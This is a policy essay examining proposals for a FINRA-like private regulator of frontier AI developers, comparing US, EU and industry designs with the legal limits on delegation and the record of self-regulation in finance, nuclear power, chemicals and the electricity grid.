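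Under the draft, the government could stop a model only by showing a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency allowed to act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. If an evaluator found that a new model could help criminals steal $300 million from banks, that alone would not be enough to block its release.

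These bills resemble company auditing more than FINRA. The law sets general duties, and private evaluators report on whether a company has met them. Financial auditors can check a profit figure against a detailed FASB standard, but AI evaluators have no agreed standard of comparable detail. Whoever writes one will have much of the power, so an audit law could still leave room for a private standard-setter.

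### The European code

The EU has gone further than the United States in binding AI developers. Its AI Act has applied to companies that supply general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act generally takes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks to the public. The Act does not specify how they should do this, and the EU relies on outside experts to fill in the details.

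A code of practice supplies the detail. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. They took comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and published the code in July 2025. The Commission and the member states then endorsed it as an adequate way to comply with the Act. If the experts had failed to produce an acceptable code, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Companies could lobby the drafters but, unlike brokerage firms on FINRA's board, had no seats or votes.

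Developers can refuse to sign the code, and Meta did, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU uses private standards bodies for a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European associations of national standards organizations, to write the technical standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The SEC's recognition gives FASB's standards a similar legal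 advantage, but the EU approves each standard separately. Thomas notes that CEN and CENELEC are made up mostly of industry participants. The standards are well behind schedule. If they are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own specifications.

### Five versions of a FINRA for AI

A supervised self-regulatory organization for AI would have more power than any of the private bodies described so far, because its rules would bind every frontier developer, subject to a federal agency's approval. Mark Thomas, who finished his law degree at Harvard in 2026, published one design in April and revised it in July. Google's June paper cited his April article and called the proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Hassabis's proposal and the plan that Bessent helped to develop followed in July.

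| Design | Board | Funding | Who must join | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | One seat for each member firm, plus independent directors | Fees from AI developers | Companies above set levels of computing power, revenue or research spending | A new federal agency |
| Thomas, July | Independent governors outnumber elected industry governors by two or three | Levy on companies that supply computing power | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, until a better test is ready | A rebuilt testing center in the Commerce Department |
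| Google | Independent directors and industry representatives, in unstated proportions | Industry | Developers above 10²⁶ operations at first, then those whose models pass a test of dangerous abilities | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency |
| Hassabis | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Mostly industry | Developers whose models reach set scores on the body's benchmarks | Federal, but he names no agency |
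| Bessent plan | Not public | Not public | Not public | SEC |

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 12 days on 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do. Both Google and Thomas therefore want to replace it, but they disagree over who should write the replacement, which would determine which companies are bound. Google would let either the new body or a federal standards agency write it, and Hassabis would leave it to the new body. Thomas gives the job to the supervising agency, because established companies would have a reason to set the criteria in their own favor.

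Thomas changed his mind on several other points between April and July. He first proposed that the government recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the self-regulatory body, with a board seat for each member. In July he argued that one seat per firm would make the board too large once it had enough independent members. He now wants members to elect the industry governors, though he would accept a seat for each founding firm at the start. New independent governors would need the support of both the industry governors and the existing independent ones, and the agency could veto them. His proposed majority is close to that of FINRA's board, which now has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

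His funding plan differs more from FINRA's. Companies that sell computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers, so no single AI developer would supply much of the budget. If customers spent $200 billion a year on computing covered by the levy, a 0.5 percent rate would raise $1 billion, somewhat less than FINRA's budget. Congress would set minimum and maximum rates, and the supervising agency would approve the budget each year.

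Thomas also borrows powers from two regulators to deal with a private body that writes too few rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's standard-setting body to propose a standard on a particular subject. The SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. Under his design, the agency could ask for a rule by a set date on, say, models that can write malicious software. If the private body missed the deadline or produced something inadequate, the agency could issue its own rule.

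A developer could not opt out of this system. It would have to pass safety tests before releasing a model, and models used only internally would also need to pass. The private body's staff would examine the developer's training and monitoring, and most disputes would end in an agreed fix. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the agency, and then to a federal court. For serious violations, the agency could suspend a model or impose large fines, and it could punish the private body for failing to enforce its rules. FINRA's members have a similar route of appeal, but the SEC does not have to approve a broker's products before they go on sale.

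Google proposes a slower start, in which outside firms would audit each company every year for the first few years, mainly to check whether it had followed its own published framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed that framework. Companies could correct problems before the auditor finished the report. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, outside auditors could test the models against them. Google does not specify penalties for a developer that refuses an audit or makes a false statement.

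Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily give the body access to a model up to 30 days before release. If its tests proved reliable, the government could require every frontier model to pass them before release in the United States. The body would initially consult developers about the tests, but later write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass. It might update the tests every three months. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the risks became serious enough, which goes well beyond FINRA's usual work.

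Foreign developers would be harder to include. Thomas would require them to follow the rules without giving them a vote, and cloud companies could offer their models only after the private body had certified the US versions. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the companies that use them in the United States would have to comply. The supervising agency would keep a register of models that had passed safety tests, though Thomas admits that a determined individual could still download a model that had not passed. Google hopes that countries will eventually recognize one another's approvals.

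None of these bodies exists. Thomas reports that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the Bessent plan in July, and the draft executive order that later failed to win support may have grown out of it. Thomas thinks a complete version would require an act of Congress. For an interim version, he suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilization, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that followed the agreed standards.

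The proposed supervisor, the Commerce Department's testing center, would also need rebuilding. The center, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. Thomas expects a good AI engineer to cost $1 million a year, so the whole budget would pay for ten. The center had no permanent head in November, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

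### Competing private regulators

Some proposals would let developers choose among several private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments set the results they want and license private companies to achieve them. For instance, a government might cap the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon and let each private regulator design its own tests. AI developers would have to hire a licensed regulator. Regulators would compete on cost and quality, and the government could revoke the license of any that let its clients exceed the limit.

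Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary form of private rule-making in 2025. Under his plan, a government would certify private bodies, and developers that joined one and followed its rules would gain protection from some lawsuits. Developers that stayed out would face ordinary liability. If a body became lax, the government could withdraw its certification, and all its members would lose their protection. That risk would give members a reason to watch one another, as nuclear utilities did after Three Mile Island. SB 813 draws on the same idea of giving developers legal protection in exchange for accepting private oversight.

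Thomas likens this kind of plan to the competition between stock exchanges, where a public company chooses which exchange's rules to follow by choosing where to list its shares. He objects that some of the private bodies would have only a few members, so the threat of losing protection together would put little pressure on anyone. He thinks each body would need a minimum number of members. He has a different objection to regulatory markets, which is that officials would need their own tests to know whether a private regulator's results were sound, and would end up repeating much of its work.

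### A federal agency that can block a release

Dario Amodei has proposed an AI agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that would give the government the final decision on a release. The FAA writes safety rules for aircraft and must certify a new design before airlines can use it, but it also authorizes some of the manufacturers' own employees to carry out checks on its behalf. An AI agency could use private expertise in the same way and still refuse a release when industry and its evaluators were satisfied.

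Amodei's plan is stricter than his own company's draft bill, which would require the Commerce Department to convince a judge before it could stop a model. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of what it defines as superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal safety agency. Congress has passed none of these bills.

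## How far does the law let a private body bind companies?

A FINRA for AI would bind companies that never agreed to its rules. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the US Constitution allows private parties to help regulate others only if a government body keeps the final say. The doctrine applies when the federal government delegates its own power, so it does not cover the White House accord or a standards body that companies join by choice.

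Two Supreme Court cases about coal set the limits. Under a 1935 law, mines covered by the law's code had to follow maximum working hours once the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal had agreed them with unions representing more than half of the miners. Minimum wages worked similarly, district by district. Large producers could therefore agree to wages that smaller rivals could not afford. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people making the rules competed with the people who had to obey them.

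Congress passed a new law in 1937. Boards of producers still proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court accepted this arrangement because the boards "function subordinately" to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes these two cases as still defining the doctrine. The working test is whether the private body is subordinate to a government agency.

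*Carter Coal* also rested on due process, the guarantee that government will not take liberty or property unfairly. Due process also binds the states, so a state law that let the largest AI developers write rules for the others could face a similar objection.

### The telephone fund

The Supreme Court applied the test again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided 6–3 on June 27, 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenue, and the FCC uses those estimates to set the percentage of eligible revenue each company must pay. If the fund needed $2 billion for a quarter and the companies expected $8 billion in eligible revenue, each would pay 25 percent.

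The Court found the nonprofit subordinate to the FCC because the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and can revise its figures, and because the nonprofit makes no policy. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamps the figures. The Court replied that it was enough that the figures "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

That sets a low constitutional bar for a supervising agency. An agency that approves rules without checking them can still lose under ordinary administrative law, as the SEC did over the Options Clearing Corporation's funding plan. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson questioned in a separate opinion whether the doctrine should exist, but no other justice joined her.

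### The horseracing authority

The fullest modern test of the doctrine came from horse racing. In 2020 Congress put doping and track safety in thoroughbred racing under a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress copied much of the law that governs FINRA but did not let the FTC change a rule because it disagreed with the policy. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. When people in racing objected to the authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to second-guess the authority.

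The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down this arrangement in November 2022. Within weeks Congress let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, borrowing the wording from the securities law. Every appeals court to consider the amended law has accepted the authority's rule-making, but the courts have split over its power to enforce the rules.

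| Date | Court | Rule-making | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Fifth Circuit | Unlawful | Not decided |
| March 2023 | Sixth Circuit | Lawful after the amendment | Lawful |
| July 2024 | Fifth Circuit | Lawful after the amendment | Unlawful |
| September 2024 | Eighth Circuit | Lawful | Probably lawful, by two votes to one |
| June 2025 | Supreme Court | Set aside the three latest rulings and told the courts to reconsider after *Consumers' Research* | Same order |
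| December 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Lawful | Lawful |
| June 2026 | Fifth Circuit | Lawful | Unlawful |

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority has issued more than 3,300 enforcement rulings. In the Fifth Circuit's latest decision, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Duncan describes one against a veterinarian. Two weeks after a ban on a substance took effect, private investigators searched his trailer and found two buckets of it. The authority accepted that he had bought it long before the ban and forgotten about it, but fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to hear his appeal.

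Duncan reasoned that investigating, searching, fining and suing are executive powers, and that the statute lets the authority use all of them without asking the FTC. The FTC can review a penalty only after the case is over, when the penalty has usually taken effect, and a person who settles may never reach the FTC. The authority can also ask a federal court to order someone to stop breaking the rules, without the FTC's involvement. Duncan compared the authority to a group of private car enthusiasts that a city allows to stop and ticket speeding drivers. The group would clearly be enforcing the speed limit, even if the police reviewed its fines.

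The Sixth Circuit considered the FTC's review of penalties sufficient. It said the FTC could also use its new power over rules to limit searches or to require the authority to get permission before bringing a case. Because the challengers had attacked the whole law instead of a particular penalty, they had to show that no application of it could be valid. Duncan answered that the FTC cannot use a rule to change a division of work that Congress fixed by statute. Congress could avoid this dispute in an AI law by expressly giving the supervising agency power to stop or take over a case.

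The Fifth Circuit's decision gives FINRA's defenders some support. Judge Duncan said that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, take enforcement away from FINRA, remove its directors for cause and end its registration. The FTC has none of these powers over the horseracing authority. But Duncan declined to say whether FINRA's own arrangement is constitutional, and noted that the older cases upholding it had not considered a challenge based on executive power.

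The Supreme Court had suspended the Fifth Circuit's earlier ruling in October 2024, allowing the authority to continue enforcement, according to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*. Parties from the Fifth and Sixth Circuit cases have since asked the Court to settle the split, and the federal government has asked it to reverse the Fifth Circuit. Those requests were pending in early September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

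### Expelling a firm before the SEC has looked

FINRA has already lost part of a similar argument. In 2022 a FINRA hearing panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a small Utah brokerage, for misusing customers' money, partly through a $5,000 monthly account fee. While Alpine appealed within FINRA, FINRA accused it of ignoring an order to stop and began a fast-track expulsion that would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the case.

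In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that it was probably unconstitutional for FINRA to expel a member firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had run out. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until then but let its hearing continue. The ruling was preliminary, left FINRA's ordinary fines and examinations in place, and did not decide whether FINRA as a whole is lawful.

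The reasoning matters for any AI body that could block a model's release. An expelled brokerage may be out of business by the time it wins an appeal. An AI developer would survive a blocked release, but if the agency took six months to overturn the decision, rivals could release better models in the meantime.

### Choosing a supervisor after *Trump v. Slaughter*

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will. Since *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal over policy. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), the decision also applies to the heads of many other independent agencies. The Court treated the Federal Reserve separately.

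Before the ruling, independence from the White House was a reason to prefer a commission such as the SEC over a cabinet department. Thomas concludes that the choice now depends on expertise and institutional fit, since any supervisor will be under political control. He would instead make the private body's board independent, by giving its members staggered terms of more than four years and letting only the board remove them.

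An independent board gives less protection than it appears to, because the supervising agency must be able to overrule it. A president who wanted weaker safety rules could leave every board member in place and tell the agency to delete the rules. Thomas accepts that the agency may need the power to edit rules, but would limit that power to certain subjects and require public comment, stated reasons and court review. If Congress drew those limits so tightly that the agency could not reject the board's policy, the law would have the same flaw that got the first horseracing law struck down.

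Leaving removal to the board also gives up one of the features Duncan counted in FINRA's favor. Thomas's design might still survive, because his agency could veto candidates for the private body's board, punish that body and enforce the rules itself. But each guarantee of independence from the president makes the private body look a little less subordinate in court.

### The Washington Legal Foundation's objection

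The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets, thinks better supervision cannot make a FINRA-like regulator constitutional. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan 2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its staff examine firms and enforce federal law, which is executive power. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, people who hold such power must be appointed by the president with the Senate's consent or, for lesser posts, by the president, a court or the head of a department. FINRA's officers are not appointed in any of these ways. The foundation made the same argument in a 2026 brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

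The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument in the horseracing case. It applied *Lebron* (1995), in which the Supreme Court treated the railway company Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it by special law for public purposes and the government had kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The horseracing authority's founders had incorporated it privately in Delaware, and the government appoints none of its directors, so the court held that the Appointments Clause did not apply. The same reasoning would probably protect FINRA.

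A 2007 Justice Department opinion gives Morgan some support, suggesting that anyone with significant and continuing federal authority is an officer, even if privately employed. Duncan replied that only the Supreme Court could adopt that view in place of *Lebron*. At an earlier stage of Alpine's case, Judge Justin Walker also thought the firm had raised a serious argument that FINRA unlawfully used executive power. Morgan's objection is therefore weak in the lower courts today, but an AI law would probably give someone a reason to take it to the Supreme Court.

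*Lebron* also limits how Congress could design an AI body. If Congress created the body and let officials choose most of its directors, the courts would probably treat it as a government agency. The directors would then have to be formally appointed, and after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss many of them at will. To keep the body private, Congress would have to let private parties choose most of the board and rely on government control of the body's decisions.

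### Supervision brings back delay

The Cato Institute's 2026 analysis of a FINRA for AI describes a trade-off in how closely the government supervises the private body. Under loose supervision, the body may use public power without answering to the public, and courts may strike it down. Close supervision adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

If an AI body updated its safety tests every three months, as Hassabis suggests, and the agency overseeing it took 240 days to review each update, the most the SEC may spend on a contested rule, two newer versions would be waiting by the time the agency ruled on the first. Meanwhile, developers would face an old test that they'd had months to prepare for.

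One reply is to make approval faster. Some FINRA rules take effect on filing, and the SEC can suspend them afterward. Cato proposes letting private bodies update technical standards continuously and having Congress set deadlines for agency review. *Consumers' Research* supports faster approval, because under the FCC's rules the nonprofit's figures count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. But those figures are the result of arithmetic, whereas a harder safety test can keep a product off the market. It would be safer for the agency to approve in advance what the test measures and how the pass mark is set, and let the private body change the questions within those limits. The body could then update the test quickly without making new policy each time.

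Cato's main proposal is to split the work among several smaller bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field. A cybersecurity body might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and a biological one to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Commerce Department's testing center would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all the bodies. Splitting the work would give each supervisor a task it could understand, but it suits narrow models better than frontier ones. A general model that can write malicious software may also be able to provide detailed information about biological viruses, so its developer would need approval from several bodies. Cato warns that developers might look for the most lenient body.

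The third reply is to leave coercion to the government. Private experts would write standards, test models and report the results, while a federal agency would impose fines, suspend models and exclude companies. The horseracing law already does this for one offense, failing to tell a buyer about certain drugs given to a horse. For that offense, the authority can only recommend that the FTC bring a case, and Duncan cited this as proof that Congress knew how to put the FTC in charge. Thomas would go less far, letting the private body conduct examinations and impose light penalties while the agency handled large fines and suspensions.

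The strongest legal reply is to leave coercion to the government, but the agency must then understand a test result well enough to defend it in court. It would need some of the expensive staff that delegation was meant to spare it. But the delay would fall mainly on contested cases, where a company has most at stake, and routine testing could go ahead without delay.

### The European limits

European law began with a stricter rule. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidize imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill, and the European Court of Justice annulled it in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The court held that an EU institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can strictly review, and may not hand over wide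 discretion to make policy. The private bodies also had to meet the duties that bound the High Authority, such as giving reasons for their decisions.

The Court has since relaxed the rule for public bodies. In 2014 it let the EU's securities regulator keep an emergency power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) because the law set detailed conditions for using it. A private AI regulator with discretion to decide which models are too dangerous to release would be much harder to defend.

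The technical standards planned for high-risk AI under the AI Act are a type of harmonised standard. The EU relies on harmonised standards without formally delegating a decision, because the Commission checks each one and companies may prove compliance with the law in other ways.

Two rulings have tied such standards more closely to the law. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder blamed cracks in a Dublin youth center on the crushed rock under its floors. A harmonised standard covered the rock, and an Irish court asked the European Court of Justice whether the European Court had the power to interpret that standard. The Court ruled that it did, because the standard was part of EU law. Private associations had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it and supervised its use.

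Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that puts legal documents online, and an Irish group called Right to Know asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the two groups, because people must be able to read the rules that decide whether a toy is legal. The ruling improves accountability, but it threatens standards bodies that get part of their income from selling their texts.

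The rulings also give the Commission more reason to check a standard closely before publishing a reference to it. After *James Elliott*, industry groups complained that finished standards were waiting too long for the Commission's approval. Europe has therefore faced a version of Cato's dilemma, even though its private standard-setters cannot fine anyone.

### AI functions, from the legally safest to the riskiest

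Under current American law, the jobs a private body could do in AI regulation rank roughly as follows. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the middle items, so their order is a judgment.

1. Publishing voluntary standards and testing models for developers who ask. The body uses no government power, so the nondelegation doctrine does not apply.
2. Recommending a test or a danger threshold that an agency then adopts as its own rule. *Consumers' Research* covers advice of this kind.
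3. Auditing developers under a law that requires audits, and reporting the findings to an agency that decides what to do.
4. Writing binding safety rules that take effect only after an agency approves them, where the agency can also rewrite them. *Adkins* supports this, and so do the horseracing rulings since 2023.
5. Writing binding rules that take effect on filing, with a power for the agency to suspend them later. The risk grows with the cost of obeying a rule before the agency has considered it.
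6. Compelling a developer to hand over records or give access to a model. The Fifth Circuit would want the agency to control such demands, while the Sixth Circuit accepts later review and the agency's power to set limits by rule.
7. Imposing fines that the agency can review. Suspending each fine until the review ends would make this safer.
8. Blocking a model's release, or expelling a developer, before the agency has reviewed the decision. *Alpine* is a direct warning against this.
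9. Making or enforcing rules that no agency can change or stop. If the largest developers controlled the body, their smaller rivals would have almost the same case as the coal producers of 1936.

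## Which features kept private rule-makers accountable, and which led to capture?

American courts require private rule-makers to be subordinate to a government agency, but a subordinate rule-maker can still serve its industry, as the NASD did under the SEC's supervision. The five questions about vetoes, boards, money, penalties and openness are therefore a better guide to capture than the legal test.

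| | FINRA | FASB | IASB | INPO | ICANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can veto a rule? | The SEC, which can also rewrite it | The SEC, though standards take effect without its approval | Each country, for its own companies | Nobody | No government since 2016; its own community can reject budgets and bylaw changes but not contracts |
| Who sits on the board? | 12 public governors, 10 from industry | Full-time members who have left their old employers | Members whom the IFRS Foundation's trustees appoint | Chief executives of the utilities it inspects | Directors whom groups within ICANN choose |
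| Who pays? | Brokerages, by compulsory fee | Listed companies, by compulsory fee | Contributors, by negotiation; buyers of licenses | Member utilities | Domain companies, by contract; about 30 percent from Verisign |
| Who can punish? | FINRA, with review by the SEC | The SEC and the courts | National regulators | The NRC, which can close a plant | ICANN, by ending a contract |
| What can outsiders see? | Rule filings and comments; little about cases it drops | Proposals, comments and the companies' accounts | Much the same as for FASB | Almost nothing | Contracts, comments and review rulings; not its papers on the .org sale |

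INPO rates worst in the table, yet it diagnosed Peach Bottom's problems long before the government acted. FINRA rates best, but its predecessor already had a board with a non-industry majority when it set aside the warnings about Allen Stanford. No feature in the table distinguishes the bodies that served the public from those that served their members, so each feature has to be judged by what it did in particular cases.

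### Why a threat from government makes an industry body stricter

The economic case for a backstop power comes from *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005), which models a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that polices fraud by its members and wants them to do well. The SRO decides how often to investigate and how heavily to punish, and the members then compete for customers. In the model, the SRO investigates less often than customers would choose.

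In a simplified example, a broker invests money for a customer who cannot see how the investment turned out. The broker can claim that it failed and pocket $10,000. If an investigator catches him, he pays $40,000, including the money he took. Cheating is profitable unless the chance of an investigation is at least 25 percent, because 25 percent of $40,000 is $10,000. If the SRO investigates only 10 percent of reported failures, his expected penalty is $4,000, so he gains $6,000 on average.

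A broker will report honestly only if his success fee is at least $6,000, because at a lower fee he would do better by cheating. Customers who understand this will offer $6,000 and won't trust a rival who offers to work for less. So nobody cheats, and every broker collects an extra $6,000 on each investment that succeeds. The SRO is restrained only by the prospect that some customers will give up and keep their money elsewhere. Lax enforcement can therefore show up as high prices in an industry with hardly any fraud, which makes it hard to notice.

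The model also includes a government agency that acts for the customers. It knows less than the SRO, so an investigation that costs the SRO $500 costs the agency $2,000, and customers pay for both. If 50 of 100 customers' investments fail and the SRO investigates 10 percent of those cases, the agency can raise the rate to 25 percent with seven or eight more investigations, at a cost of about $15,000. That saves the 50 successful customers $300,000 in success fees. The brokers lose their extra fee and the customers whom the agency's higher costs drive away. In the model, the threat of government enforcement therefore leads the SRO to investigate 25 percent of cases itself, just enough to keep the agency out.

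*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) tested government oversight in a laboratory experiment with 168 people in Prague. One player acted as the self-regulatory organization (SRO) and chose how often to investigate, and a second player, acting as the government, could then add investigations. In the main version, if the government did nothing, the SRO's members did best when it investigated 32 percent of the time, which earned them 17 units and the customers 7. When the government could respond, the SRO's best choice rose to 67 percent, which earned its members 11 units and the customers 13.

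By the last rounds, 50 to 60 percent of pairs played as the model predicts, compared with about 11 percent expected from random choices. Van Koten and Ortmann consider the prediction confirmed, which is a little generous because players acting as SROs often failed to foresee the government's response. Players acting as the government nearly always made their best choice, but the experimenters had told them what each choice would pay and paid them according to the customers' gains.

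A real agency has neither advantage. The model assumes that the agency will find cheating whenever it investigates, though at a higher cost than the SRO. If its inspectors could not recognize the fraud, investigating every case would add nothing to the SRO's 10 percent, and the SRO would have no reason to do more. An agency that delegates because it knows too little may well be unable to recognize the fraud.

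A government backstop fails if the agency cannot detect misconduct or expects the private body to deal with what the agency finds. The backstop worked at Peach Bottom, where Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO but gave way to the NRC, though the NRC needed a tip from engineers at the plant. The SEC had power over the Nasdaq dealers but had not discovered their misconduct. In Stanford's case, it had strong suspicions but passed them to the NASD.

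An SRO can also make customers less careful. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) showed in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* that the threat of SRO investigations can crowd out the penalty customers impose when they stop trusting someone, leaving members better off and customers worse off.

### Chemical plants

In his book on INPO, Joseph Rees stressed one feature, the members' fear that one company's failure would hurt all the others. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they appeared only in industries that the public and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The chemical industry was one. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable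 opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste, for example, but set no target for how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program, but had never done so.

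King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used data on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, taken from a federal register in which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and compared the prediction with what the plant reported. Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than other companies.

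The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 other companies sped up their reductions, while members continued at their old pace. This difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that method can detect an effect only in the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. So the program may not have made members worse, but there is no sign that it made them better.

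King and Lenox suggested that such a code might even protect poor performers. Membership makes clean and dirty companies look alike, and a company that has had an accident can cite it as proof that it took care. They proposed that "informed outsiders" administer penalties, because a trade association's own officials lack independence and antitrust law limits their freedom to punish competitors.

The industry later moved in that direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it replied to Lenox that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security program with outside verification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programs tend to be backed by the threat of government regulation or campaigning groups and to have an impartial check on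 compliance.

### The power grid

Chemical companies share only a reputation with their rivals, but electric utilities share a physical network, so a fault on one company's line can black out customers hundreds of miles away. Self-regulation still did not work among utilities, which suggests that mutual dependence is not enough to make it work.

Utilities formed the National Electric Reliability Council in 1968, three years after a blackout across the northeastern United States. The council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), wrote reliability criteria that companies followed voluntarily. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) describes this system as relying entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. First and Faugust are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, and they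 think well of the system that replaced the voluntary one.

The industry lost confidence in the voluntary system during the 1990s, when utilities began to compete for customers. In 1997 a panel appointed by the Council recommended compulsory standards, an independent board and federal oversight. A government task force agreed that voluntary rules would not survive competition. The Council borrowed much of its new design from the self-regulatory bodies under the SEC, and its board had approved draft legislation by February 1999. Several bills in Congress included the draft, but none passed.

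On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut off power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's standards had directly contributed to it. The standards still stayed voluntary for a while. A new set took effect in April 2005, and NERC expected companies to comply "as a matter of good utility practice".

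Congress made the standards compulsory in August 2005, using nearly the same wording that NERC and the industry had agreed on six years earlier. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, FERC certifies one private body to write and enforce reliability standards. That body must be independent of the companies but represent them fairly, spread its fees equitably among electricity users, and use impartial procedures for penalties. NERC filed 102 standards in April 2006, and FERC approved an initial set of 83. FERC can also enforce approved standards itself, according to its filing with the White House budget office.

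NERC was slow to require winter preparation, even under FERC's supervision. After cold weather shut down power plants in Texas in February 2011, NERC relied on voluntary guidance, although FERC could have ordered it to write a standard. Compulsory cold-weather standards came only after a worse freeze left millions of Texans without power in February 2021.

The experience of the grid and the chemical industry suggests that INPO's success depended on all the conditions Rees identifies, including the small number of operators, the lack of competition and the NRC's power to close a plant. The grid companies had the strongest shared interest of all, but no regulator could punish them for breaking the standards. Even with all these conditions in place, INPO failed at Davis-Besse.

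### Willing and unwilling firms

One difficulty is that peer pressure has the least effect on the companies that most need to improve. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Among plants that promised to regulate themselves, those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep the promise. Philadelphia Electric under James Everett fits this pattern, as do repeat offenders among financial advisers.

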